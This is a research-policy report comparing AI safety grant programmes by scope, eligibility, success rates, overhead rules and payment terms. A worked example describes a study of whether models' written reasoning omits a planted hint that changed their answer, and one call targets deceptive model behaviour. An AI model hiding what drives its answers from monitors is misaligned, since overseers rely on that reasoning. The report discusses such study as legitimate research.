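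The partners were interested in AI agents that belong to different owners. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains that most safety evaluations study models in isolation, although groups of agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the individual agents. For example, if thousands of companies' trading agents all sell when a price falls, they could together cause a crash, even if each agent is following a cautious rule.

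Schmidt Sciences published a separate agenda for this call, with four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and oversight. It stressed test environments because progress in the other areas is hard to evaluate or compare without them. It said a good environment should use frontier agents with realistic tools, and that researchers should be able to say when its results would also hold outside the simulation.

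#### Would companies do it anyway?

Reviewers used slightly reworded versions of the six criteria from the Science of Trustworthy AI call, plus two others. For one of the two, "philanthropic fit", they judged whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem.

A company that runs shopping agents will pay to stop other agents from cheating them, because it would bear the losses. It has much less reason to study how a failure spreads through thousands of agents with different owners, since others would suffer most of the damage. Research on how failures spread therefore has a better claim to charitable money. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, the partners excluded commercial products for the same reason but welcomed open tools and basic research that might later have commercial uses.

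In the Challenge Fund's additionality test, AISI asked whether a particular project would happen without its grant, while the joint call's partners asked whether businesses would solve the problem. A university team that could not afford to build a fraud detector for shopping agents might pass AISI's test but fail the partners'.

Reviewers have to predict what companies will do, and Google DeepMind probably knows more about that than the other partners. But Google also has a financial interest in the prediction, because it would save money if charities paid for research its own products needed. The criterion at least gives the other partners a clear reason to object to such a project.

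#### Conditions from each funder

The last criterion covers considerations specific to each funder. Schmidt Sciences, which managed the call, told applicants that a project's funder might add limits or guidance to the award. For example, Schmidt Sciences' own 10% cap on indirect costs applies only to projects it funds.

This probably made it easier for a charity, a company and a public agency to share a call, because none of them had to accept all of the others' rules. But applicants have to plan a budget without knowing who will pay, as applicants to the Alignment Project did. In the joint call, though, these considerations are part of the selection criteria, so a funder's preferences may affect who wins as well as what the winners have to sign.

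### Earlier grants and the 2026 results

The Science of Trustworthy AI programme, previously called AI Safety Science, had made two rounds of awards before 2026. The first gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticises exaggerated claims about AI. At least four of the projects studied systems of many agents, so the foundation was already interested in the subject before the joint call.

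The second round, from a 2025 call on inference-time compute (the computing power a model uses while working on an answer), supported 20 projects. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). UT Austin ECE's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a project to remove sensitive information from both a model's reasoning and its final answers. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon want models' step-by-step explanations to reflect how they actually reached an answer, according to Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award*. All three projects closely resemble titles on the foundation's list for this round.

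| Call | Scope | Grant size | Length | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time compute (2025) | Applicants name the most critical problem | Up to $500,000 | 12 to 18 months | 20 projects |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (2026) | Three aims and 38 sets of questions | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | 1 to 3 years | Due in summer; none found |
| Interpretability pilot (2026) | Deceptive behaviour in language models | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Due in summer; none found |
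| Multi-agent safety (2026) | Four research areas | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 2 years | Due in autumn; none found |

The foundation does not appear to have announced any winners from the 2026 calls. On 20 September, the programme's page still listed only projects from the two earlier rounds. The foundation may have told the winners privately, since funders often publish names only after grant agreements are in place.

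### Does the agenda steer applicants?

An applicant with two good ideas will probably submit the one closer to the agenda. If the foundation has misjudged the field, it will therefore receive many proposals that reflect its mistake, and may take their number as a sign that it was right.

The joint call gives some grounds for this worry. Schmidt Sciences says three papers inspired it, and each came from one of the partners (Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation). The partners also asked researchers to test and strengthen the existing protocols that agents use to communicate, because widely used protocols are hard to replace. That may well be right, but a researcher who thinks the existing protocols cannot be fixed would have struggled to win a grant. The only protocol the agenda names in this passage, A2A, originally came from Google.

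The foundation replies that its questions "are not exhaustive" and that it welcomes proposals on questions it hasn't listed. It also says that experts from universities, industry and non-profits informed the main agenda. That agenda sets priorities only for 2026, and Schmidt Sciences promised in its 2024 draft to revise it regularly.

This helps a researcher who has a new question about misalignment, but not one who thinks that most of the harm will come from people misusing AI and that better safeguards or regulation are the solution, since both are out of scope. The foundation does leave some basic questions about misalignment open, such as when it is useful to describe a model as having a "goal" and when simpler habits explain its behaviour better. A researcher who doubts that AI systems have goals could therefore win a grant to argue that position.

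In its 2025 call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, Schmidt Sciences asked researchers to say in up to 500 words what they thought the most critical safety problem or opportunity was. It gave a few examples, which it said were not meant to "direct or constrain" anyone. Even so, four of the 20 winning titles are about whether a model's written reasoning is faithful or useful for monitoring, the first example the foundation spelled out. The examples may have had little influence, since the subject was already popular and the other 16 projects range from robots to moral reasoning.

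## How broad a call should be

All four funders told applicants that their lists of topics were only examples, but they disagreed about how much of the field one call should cover. AISI wrote in *Systemic Safety Grants* that it wanted the grants to help found a new field of research. It later opened the Alignment Project to people who had never thought about alignment. The AI Safety Fund considered only projects on the risks it had named.

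A broad call can bring in ideas the funder hasn't had, while a narrow one can fill a known gap that nobody is working on. University researchers get more credit for a clever paper than for a dull but necessary test, so the funder may have to ask for the test specifically.

An open competition can leave a question neglected even when it is in scope. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset and no agreed measure of success. A rival proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, but if panels keep doing so, the lack of earlier research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

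Part of this disagreement is about facts. A broad call brings in new fields only if outsiders apply and win funding, while filling a gap with a narrow call requires good researchers who will change topic for the money.

### One proposal under every scope text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can monitor that text for signs of trouble. This works only if the text reflects what drives the answer. A team could test this by giving models medical exam questions and adding a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If a model switches to B but justifies it only by the patient's symptoms, its stated reasoning leaves out the hint that changed its answer. The team would repeat the test with thousands of questions and several models.

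| Call | In scope as written? | What the team would have to change | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Probably not | Choose a system, define its safe behaviour and show how the test helps to establish it | Every proposal must state a notion of end-to-end safety |
| AISI: Systemic Safety Grants | No | Study the people who rely on the reasoning | Work on the models themselves is out |
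| AISI: Challenge Fund | Yes | Very little | The topic is within AISI's remit, but the work must depend on the grant |
| AISI and partners: Alignment Project | Probably | Add a way to reduce the danger | Projects should develop mitigations |
| AI Safety Fund: biosecurity, cybersecurity | No | Test reasoning about biological or cyber tasks only | Projects must concern the named risk |
| AI Safety Fund: AI agents | Probably not | Test agents that act, not models that answer questions | Oversight of agents is a listed topic |
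| Schmidt Sciences: Science of Trustworthy AI | Yes | Add an argument that the test is valid | The agenda includes this question |
| Schmidt Sciences: interpretability pilot | Partly | Look inside the models and beat methods that only read the text | Projects must detect or correct deceptive behaviour |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners: multi-agent safety | No | Study agents that interact | Safety research on single agents is out |

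The Science of Trustworthy AI call is the best fit. In its agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks when a model's written reasoning is faithful to its decision-making, which is nearly the team's question. But Schmidt Sciences turns down evaluations without a validity argument. The hint test shows that a model failed to mention one influence the researchers had planted, so the team would have to argue that this result is evidence about influences nobody planted.

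NSF would have allowed the team to study a language model, because its call included general-purpose systems that others may later apply in many fields. But the share of answers with faithful reasoning is not a safety property of a whole system. The team could choose an agent that issues refunds, for example, and aim to show that a monitor reading its reasoning stops 99% of improper payments under stated conditions. The hint test would then be one step in the validation plan, and most of the 15 pages would cover other work.

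The measurement alone would be a weak fit for the Alignment Project because AISI wanted projects to develop mitigations. The team could add a training method that keeps the model's reasoning faithful, or a monitor that detects when the reasoning is unreliable. If the researchers were still unsure, they could apply and let AISI decide, as it encouraged people in doubt to do. The Challenge Fund's scope was easier to satisfy. Its harder condition was additionality, meaning that the research would not otherwise occur. AI companies already study this question, so the team would have to explain what it could do that those companies won't.

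The Systemic Safety Grants would have required a different study. AISI ruled out work to make a model's answers more factual, and a test of whether its reasoning is honest is almost as focused on the model itself. The team could instead ask whether patients accept wrong medical advice more readily when a chatbot shows persuasive reasoning, since AISI's own sample problem was about people's reliance on such advice. That study would need human participants and probably a psychologist, and it would not answer the original question. AISI funded some borderline work on models, so an unrevised proposal might have been accepted, but the team could not have counted on it.

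How broad a call is for an applicant therefore depends on the project they already have. The Systemic Safety Grants covered areas ranging from courts to the water supply, but this team would have needed a different project to qualify. Schmidt Sciences, despite listing nine exclusions, would have accepted the team's existing project almost unchanged.

### The same exercise for a hospital

Suppose another team wants to study what happens when the AI system that books a hospital's operating theatres double-books surgeons or goes down.

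The hospital team's project fits the Systemic Safety Grants closely. AISI's examples included contingency plans for AI failures and research on who is responsible for the risks when hospitals adopt AI. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists two related projects among the winners. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them, and Haris Shuaib of Newtons Tree is working on the oversight of language models in clinics. The hospital team could also have applied to the Challenge Fund under societal resilience.

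NSF named healthcare as a suitable domain but wanted methods that "go beyond specific problem instances". A general method for showing that a scheduler never leaves the emergency department without a surgeon might qualify, but an account of what went wrong at one hospital on one day would not.

The other calls mostly do not fit this team's project. The Alignment Project would be a poor fit because an ordinary booking error is not a dangerous action that an AI system attempts. The AI Safety Fund's agents call might have worked if the scheduler were an AI agent, but its other two calls would not have. For the Science of Trustworthy AI, the team could use the hospital to check whether a safety test predicts real behaviour, since the agenda includes healthcare as one setting for such checks. The multi-agent call would fit only if several organisations' agents were competing for the same surgeons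 or beds.

The two teams would therefore rank the calls in nearly opposite orders. A researcher could find most of these calls narrow and still have one that suits her perfectly, so there is a case for having several funders with different scopes. Having several funders helps less when their calls open in different years, as these did.

### What success rates can and cannot tell us

For three programmes, the published figures are good enough to calculate a success rate.

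| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Share of applications funded | Share of shortlist funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Under 7% | 24% |
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Under 8% | 59% |
| AI Safety Fund, three calls | Over 100 | Not published | 11 | Under 11% | Unknown |

A success rate depends mainly on how much money is available, so the AI Safety Fund having the highest rate is not good evidence for narrow calls. AISI's £4 million paid for 20 Systemic Safety Grants. With £8 million, it could have funded 40 of the same applicants, doubling the success rate without changing the call.

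The number of applications also depends on more than scope. The Alignment Project's first form had a 1,200-word limit, the grants went up to £1 million, and researchers anywhere could apply. More people will apply for that than for a one-year grant that only a UK organisation can lead. The 59% figure mostly reflects how strict AISI was at the first stage.

A high success rate can be a bad sign. If a call is so narrow that only five teams apply and all five win, the rate is 100%, but the funder had no proposals to choose between. A low rate may mean that a vague call attracted hopeless proposals, or that a good call attracted more excellent work than the funder could afford. Irving's remark that about 100 of the Alignment Project's applications were very promising is more informative because it is about quality. It suggests that roughly one in eight applicants proposed work that AISI very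 much wanted. But his own team made that judgement, and we can't tell from it which gaps those proposals would have filled.

### Evidence from medicine and the military

Better evidence on targeting comes from outside AI. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) studies how scientists respond when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, requests proposals on particular diseases, populations or methods. Myers compared 453 requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million, with the past publications of scientists who might apply. If scientists apply to requests far from their earlier work only when the money is very good, the pattern of applications shows how much money it takes to get them to change topic.

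In a 2018 working paper, Myers estimates that a funder would have to offer a scientist four times as much money, or about $1 million more a year, to shift the scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he describes as a qualitatively small difference. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

By that standard, a one-year grant of £200,000 is unlikely to draw researchers far from their current topics. Applicants also have to allow for the chance of rejection. At the Systemic Safety Grants' success rate, applying for a maximum grant was worth about £13,000 on average, before counting the time spent on the proposal. Schmidt Sciences' largest grants, at about $1.7 million a year, are in the right range. Changing topic may be cheaper in AI than in medicine, since a machine-learning researcher can often study a new question with the same computers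 and models, while a biologist may need new animals and equipment. Still, most applicants to these calls will probably propose something close to what they already do, as NSF's first winners mostly did.

Targeted grants can still be good value despite their high cost, though. In the working paper, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. In the published version, he concludes that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost.

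A later study of the US Air Force supports open calls. The Air Force gives research grants to small companies. In its conventional competitions it specifies the product it wants, but from 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies suggested their own ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they made winners more likely to win further grants of the same kind ("lock-in").

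The design is strong because both types of competition ran at the same time. In an earlier version of the paper, Howell and colleagues (2022) used records from 2003 to 2019 to compare companies that narrowly won a competition with those that narrowly lost it. Companies on either side of the cut-off should be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. The researchers also found evidence that openness itself helps, beyond attracting different companies, such as less established ones.

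It is unclear how far this carries over to AI safety. The Air Force was buying technology from companies, which can sell a good product elsewhere, but few AI safety results have a market like that. The conventional competitions were also narrower than any of the AI safety calls compared here, because the Air Force had specified what to build. The AI Safety Fund named a risk and a few topics but mostly let researchers choose the question. The closest equivalent to a conventional competition is the Frontier Model Forum's laboratory study with Sentinel Bio.

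An earlier finding by Howell and colleagues (2021) helps to reconcile the two studies. They report that winning did increase innovation in conventional competitions where the Air Force had been less specific. The NIH requests, which seem to have been worth their cost, named a disease or a method and let the scientists design the project. Together the studies suggest that a funder can safely name the problem but should be wary of specifying the solution. This reading is tentative because the two programmes are quite different, but it is more favourable to the AI Safety Fund's calls and the Schmidt agenda than critics of narrow calls might expect. The lock-in result is less favourable to the AI Safety Fund, since SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won in both of its rounds.

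### The cost of volume

Reviewers have to read the applications that a broad call attracts. Applications to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Generative AI has probably contributed to the rise by making proposals quicker to write. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, also blames tighter finances, which leave researchers with fewer calls to apply to.

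CRANE, a UKRI-supported network of cybersecurity researchers, had about £580,000 to award in grants of up to £50,000. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them. Ten days later, Jones (2026) reported in *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* that CRANE had promised to review all the applications again after academics objected.

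CRANE (2026) warned in its call that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An AI tool could remove half the applications without breaking the promise about ranking, because the panel would still rank the rest. But few applicants would have understood the text that way, and nobody is accountable for a rejection that no person has reviewed.

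CRANE's call is an imperfect example of the problems with broad scope, because it was limited to cybersecurity and to the network's own members, each of whom could lead only one proposal. Within those limits its themes were open-ended, and several, such as protecting AI systems from manipulation, would have suited an AI safety funder. The amount CRANE asked applicants to write was a more avoidable problem. Its expression of interest collected little more than names, a title, keywords and a rough budget, to speed up the later review. Applicants for the largest grants could then write up to 4,000 words, more than three times the limit on the Alignment Project's first form, though CRANE's maximum grant was a twentieth of the Alignment Project's. A broad call with a short first stage can waste less effort than a narrower one that requires full proposals from the start.

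#### Could AI do the first cut well?

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) compared scores from six open-weight models with experts' scores on 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and 0 when there is no relationship. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers. The reviewers didn't agree much with one another either, with a correlation of 0.24, slightly higher than the model's.

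The model agreed much less with the panels that compare proposals at the end. Its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Yusuf concludes that AI scores are too weak to replace the panel but might help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. Rejecting half of all applications goes well beyond that. But these were fairly small models, and today's best ones may do better.

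In a broad call, how the tool treats proposals from unexpected disciplines matters more than its average performance, because those are the proposals the funder hoped to attract. The same is true of human reviewers who are tired and have only an hour to spare.

#### Other ways to cope

UKRI itself has been more careful with AI. Two weeks before the CRANE story, UKRI (2026) announced eight measures for handling applications, including a trial to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. Others include early rejection by staff and limits on applications where UKRI expects many.

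Limits on applications would be a poor match for a call meant to attract outsiders. They often apply to institutions, and UKRI has run one competition in which each organisation could lead only one application. As Salmon points out, this moves the selection work to universities, which may be less experienced at it. A university with one place would probably give it to its established AI group rather than to a cryptographer with an unusual idea.

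UKRI is also expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The method suits popular calls because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. It should work best when applicants understand each other's work, but in the Alignment Project an economist might have had to judge a proposal on training algorithms. Applicants to a narrow call know the subject but are also direct rivals.

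### Data that would settle the matter

The most useful missing figure is the number of applications by topic. It would show, for example, whether the AI Safety Fund has no project on agent identity because no strong candidates applied or because reviewers preferred other work, two problems with different remedies. AISI could publish these figures fairly easily for the Alignment Project, because every applicant had to choose a priority area on the form.

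Funders could also report what share of their winners were new to AI safety, which anyone with the list of names could check against earlier publications. The share of newcomers among applicants matters just as much. If 40% of applicants were newcomers but only 10% of winners were, the call attracted new people but the selection process favored those already in the field. It would also help to know how many newcomers were still working on safety two years after their grants ended, since a broad call doesn't build the field if they leave after 12 months of funding.

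The hardest thing to measure is whether the research filled the gap the funder named, and this requires the funder to describe the gap before it sees any results. NSF came close when it said its programme would succeed if developers could explain why their systems are safe in unpredictable environments and support this with rigorous evidence. In 2028, when the last grants should have ended, someone could ask developers whether they can do this and whether they use any method the programme paid for.

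To test breadth directly, a funder could copy the Air Force and split its money between an open competition and one on named problems, run both at once with the same reviewers and grant sizes, and keep the scores of applicants who narrowly lost. Schmidt Sciences ran a broad call and a narrow one with deadlines nine days apart in 2026, but they covered different subjects and offered different amounts of money. Most AI safety rounds are also too small for this comparison. With 11 or 20 winners, only a huge effect would be detectable, so several funders would have to pool their records. Confidentiality need not prevent this, since UKRI has already given researchers who study AI in peer review access to data on up to 2,000 proposals.

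## Who may apply and on what financial terms

A researcher whose project fits a call may still be unable to apply because she works in an ineligible country, for a company, or independently. If she wins a grant, accepting it may be expensive for her employer.

| Call | Where the lead can be based | Eligible organisations | Can a company lead? | Researchers without a host | Limit per lead researcher |
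|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US | Universities, colleges and research or educational non-profits | No | No | One proposal per deadline, two awards in total |
| AISI: Systemic Safety Grants | UK | Universities, public bodies, civil society and businesses | Yes | No | One application as lead, one more as co-lead |
| AI Safety Fund: three calls | Anywhere | Academic laboratories, non-profits and companies | Yes, if mission-driven | Yes | None known |
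| AISI: Challenge Fund | Anywhere | Academic institutions and non-profits | No | No | None known |
| AISI and partners: Alignment Project | Anywhere | Academic institutions, non-profits and companies | Yes, for some of the funders | Yes, if matched with a host | None, if each proposal is distinct |
| Schmidt Sciences: Science of Trustworthy AI | Anywhere | Universities, national laboratories, institutes and non-profits | Not listed | Not listed | Several proposals allowed |
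| Schmidt Sciences and partners: multi-agent safety | Anywhere | Universities and other non-profits | No, but it can be a partner | Yes, with a sponsor or host | Several proposals allowed |

Funders were often more flexible about the rest of the team. AISI let researchers abroad co-lead a Systemic Safety Grant, but international partners could receive at most 30% of the money, which came to £60,000 for the largest grant.

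### What the rules protect

National restrictions mainly protect taxpayers' money. The host organisation signs the agreement, employs the staff and is accountable for the spending, and a government can enforce these responsibilities more easily at home. NSF required even US universities to justify any spending at their overseas campuses. But a public funder can choose to fund foreign institutions, as AISI did in the Alignment Project. It accepted any academic institution that could receive money from the main research funder in that institution's country, so it did not have to vet unfamiliar universities from scratch.

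Schmidt Sciences' rules are based more on US charity law. In the multi-agent call, it limited recipients to educational, scientific and other charitable organisations, so companies could not lead. A foreign university or non-profit also had to show that it was equivalent to a US charity. Schmidt Sciences pays an outside service, NGOSource, to check this. The check can take up to 90 days for an organisation NGOSource has not assessed before.

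Companies applying to the Alignment Project were subject to a British subsidy rule meant to keep public money from giving one business an unfair advantage over another. The AI Security Institute warned that an organisation selling goods or services on a market might be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the previous three financial years. The rule would not normally apply to a university doing fundamental research, but it might apply to a research group that sold AI models. Private investors in the coalition could instead offer companies money in exchange for shares.

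Limits per researcher reduce the number of proposals and stop a few well-known laboratories from collecting most of the grants. NSF also prohibited applicants from volunteering their own money towards a project, which probably helped poorer universities because richer ones could not use such contributions to make their proposals look like better value.

Some rules guard against conflicts of interest. In the clearest example, NSF bans proposals involving its private partners' staff, because those partners could read the reviews.

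### Researchers without a host

These rules are hardest on independent researchers and on small, new organisations. For the Systemic Safety Grants, every project lead had to be employed by an eligible organisation.

The Alignment Project was more open, but its rules were hard to follow. AISI told independent researchers in one answer that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the grant, and in another that it would decide case by case. It also defined affiliation as an employment contract lasting for the whole grant. Taken literally, this meant the host organisation would have had to employ a researcher it might not know. The same definition stopped most PhD students, including typical British ones, from leading projects. Students in the Netherlands could have led them if their universities employed them, as is usual there.

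In the multi-agent call, an independent researcher could apply alone but had to join an eligible non-profit or find a fiscal sponsor before receiving money. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages a grant for someone else's project. Sponsors usually charge a fee, which would probably count towards Schmidt Sciences' limit on indirect costs. The AI Safety Fund was the most open, because it invited independent researchers to apply in their own right.

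New organisations face further difficulties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked applicants' legal registration and financial viability, and a group with one year of accounts will find those checks harder to pass than an old university will. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also rules out the costs of setting up a new entity, such as registration fees and a website, so the founders of a new safety laboratory would have had to pay these themselves. AISI presumably did not want to create organisations that might not outlast a six-month project, but new organisations are one way for a young field to grow.

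### What a $1 million grant pays for

Universities spend part of a grant on indirect costs such as buildings, IT and administration. The American Institute of Physics explains that US universities negotiate a rate for these with the federal government, as a percentage of direct costs such as researchers' salaries. At a rate of 50%, a university receives another 50 cents for every dollar of eligible direct costs.

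If a university with a 55% overhead rate receives $1 million in total, about $645,000 goes to direct costs and about $355,000, or 55% of that amount, goes to overhead. Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10% of the whole award, which allows at most $100,000 for overhead and leaves at least $900,000 for research. The difference is often smaller in practice, because universities usually exclude some direct costs, such as large equipment, when they calculate overhead.

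The limit on indirect costs gives the researchers about $255,000 more to spend, but it doesn't reduce what the university spends to support them. If indirect costs really are 55% of direct costs, a project with $900,000 of direct costs also has $495,000 of indirect costs. Schmidt Sciences pays $100,000 of that, and the university has to cover the other $395,000, perhaps from tuition fees or its endowment.

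Some universities may refuse on those terms. They may also worry that accepting 10% from a foundation weakens their case for 55% from the government. But a negotiated rate averages the costs of chemistry laboratories and offices. A small AI theory group that needs desks and laptops probably costs much less to support, so its university might lose little by accepting.

The other funders' rules fall between these two. The table applies them to a project with 500,000 in staff costs and 200,000 in other direct costs, in each funder's currency.

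| Rule | Overhead the funder would pay |
|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences: 10% of the total award | Up to about 78,000 |
| AISI, Alignment Project: 20% of staff costs | 100,000 |
| ARIA: 25% of staff costs and 5% of other costs | 135,000 |
| NSF: a university's negotiated rate, here 55% | 385,000 |

AISI and ARIA also let organisations calculate their own overhead, so the figures for those two are not limits. The 20% option is quicker because it requires no further documents. Businesses and charities in the Systemic Safety Grants had the same choice under Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations*. Subcontractors in that programme could normally recover only 80% of their full costs.

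Applicants to the multi-agent call did not know which funder would pay them. The project in the table could receive only 78,000 for overhead from Schmidt Sciences, but 135,000 from ARIA if ARIA applied its usual rules.

NSF set no special limit on indirect costs. At an indirect cost rate of 55%, its largest Foundation grant of $800,000 would leave about $516,000 for direct costs, or $172,000 a year over three years.

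### The dispute over federal rates

US universities nearly lost these rates in 2025, when the National Institutes of Health announced a 15% cap on indirect costs in February and the Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense announced similar caps over the next four months. At 15%, the university in the example would have had about $870,000 of its $1 million for research, close to what Schmidt Sciences' limit allows.

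A cap is attractive because more of each grant goes directly to research. Universities replied that indirect cost payments support the infrastructure research depends on, and that the agencies had ignored the law and their existing agreements. They sued over all four caps and won every case, according to the American Council on Education's timeline, *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026).

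A federal judge struck down NSF's cap in June 2025. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that the court thought the cap would force universities to share the cost of research, which NSF may not legally require as a condition of eligibility. The government appealed but later dropped the case, and an order of 30 September 2025, published by the Association of American Universities, dismissed the appeal and made the ruling final. In the NIH case, which lasted longer, the government lost on appeal in January 2026 and did not go to the Supreme Court (FABBS, *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*, 2026).

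Federal rules say that organisations with no negotiated indirect cost rate may use a 15% rate, according to a summary of the NSF case by Midpage, a legal research service. This helps small non-profits that can't spare the staff to negotiate.

The 2026 spending law also stops NSF and several other agencies from changing the negotiated rates, according to extracts published by APLU, an association of public universities. In the accompanying statement, Congress acknowledged "room for improvement", especially in how clearly universities account for these costs. University associations have proposed a replacement called the FAIR model, which would budget more precisely for the cost of supporting each project. The administration, meanwhile, included the 15% cap in its 2027 budget request.

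The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took a different approach in May 2026, proposing new rules for federal grants. NAICU, an association of private colleges, explains in *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking* that the proposal leaves negotiated rates alone because Congress had blocked a cap. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026) argue that universities would still recover less, since the government would stop paying for journal subscriptions and would pay for most publication fees only with prior approval. OMB had planned for the rules to take effect on 1 October, but they were still a proposal on 7 December, according to McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026). For now, universities with NSF grants keep their negotiated rates.

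### When the money arrives

The AI Security Institute (AISI) originally planned to pay Challenge Fund winners only when they finished their projects. Three months after the launch, it switched to monthly payments in arrears, partly to help smaller organisations with cash flow. This was an improvement, but winners still had to cover each month's costs before being paid.

Suppose a small non-profit spends £20,000 a month on a project, and AISI pays each month's costs a month after that month ends. By the time the first payment arrives, the non-profit has spent £40,000 of its own money. A university could easily cover this, but an organisation with three employees might be unable to pay them.

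Applicants to the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have to both wait for payment and show that they need it. AISI required additionality in the Challenge Fund and asked Alignment Project applicants to justify why they needed financial help. A non-profit with no reserves can easily show that it needs the grant but can't afford to wait for the money, while a wealthy university can wait but may struggle to explain why it couldn't pay for the work itself. AISI could solve the non-profit's problem by paying in advance, which it was willing to do once per project in exceptional cases.

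#### Hiring a postdoctoral researcher

Payment terms also affect whom a project can hire. Postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), who have finished a PhD, usually work on fixed-term contracts. Few good candidates will move cities, let alone countries, for a six-month job.

NSF's terms made it easiest to hire people for several years. The agency offered standard grants of up to three or four years and set the full amount at the start, so a university could advertise a two- or three-year job as soon as it had the award.

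Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each new gift depends partly on progress. This lets it stop funding a project that is failing and quickly change the terms of one that needs something different. But a university that offers a two-year contract risks having to pay for the second year itself. Some universities can't legally advertise a job until they have all the money for it. If they can prove this, Schmidt Sciences will consider paying for several years of a postdoc's work up front.

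Hiring was hardest for projects that AISI funded directly, because AISI recommended that they last only four to six months and preferred them to start about two weeks after the agreement was signed. Applicants could add time for recruitment or ask for a later start, but most would probably have used people they already employed. Projects funded by other coalition members could last up to two years, long enough for a normal postdoc contract. But if the lead researcher moved to another university, the grant agreement would end, and the postdoc could lose their job.

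The Systemic Safety Grants lasted a year, and AISI ruled out extensions except in special circumstances under equality law. If a team took four months to find a postdoc, it had eight months left.

### Computing time and access to models

Several of the grants came with computing resources as well as cash. The Alignment Project offered Amazon's cloud credits and credits for using companies' models. Its applicants could also ask for dedicated hardware if their research needed extra security. In the Science of Trustworthy AI call, applicants could choose between money for computing and time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. AISI considered computing support for Challenge Fund projects case by case. NSF's call offered no computing resources, so applicants had to include computing in their budgets.

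Free computing credits are worth more than their face value, because a university can't charge overhead on them. If a university charges 55% overhead on cloud services, $100,000 of computing uses up $155,000 of a cash grant. But credits tie a team to one supplier, and credits for a company's model don't usually let researchers inspect its weights, as an interpretability project would need to.

### Does eligibility matter more than scope?

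Funders set many rules about who can apply. The lists of winners suggest that these rules shape which organisations get the money more than scope does.

| Programme | Projects | Led by universities |
|---|---|---|
| NSF: first round | 11 | 11 |
| AISI: Systemic Safety Grants | 20 | 17 |
| AI Safety Fund: open calls | 11 | 4 |

At least eight of the AI Safety Fund's 11 winners are based outside Britain and could not have led a Systemic Safety Grant. The University of Toronto and Faculty AI, a British company, could not have applied to NSF.

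Letting everyone apply isn't enough to give funders a varied portfolio. Businesses and charities could lead Systemic Safety Grants, but universities won nearly all of them. NSF accepted applications from non-profits, but none led a project in the first round. The Alignment Project's winners came from far fewer countries than its applicants did. Universities have staff who help with applications and can wait to be paid, which may partly explain their success. They may also have sent more or better proposals.

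A call's scope seems to have influenced what the winners study more than the type of organisation did. Universities dominate both the NSF and the systemic lists, but most of NSF's first winners study robots, vehicles and power systems, while many of AISI's winners study public services, workplaces and institutions. The difference in country can't explain this, since Britain has plenty of roboticists and the US has plenty of people who study hospitals and courts. In the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call, Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights both won money for the uplift studies that the fund had asked for, although they are very different organisations.

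A funder that wants to support small safety organisations therefore has to do more than make them eligible. For example, it could pay them in advance or find hosts for independent researchers before the deadline instead of after it.

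## How far public rules limit what a government funder can aim at

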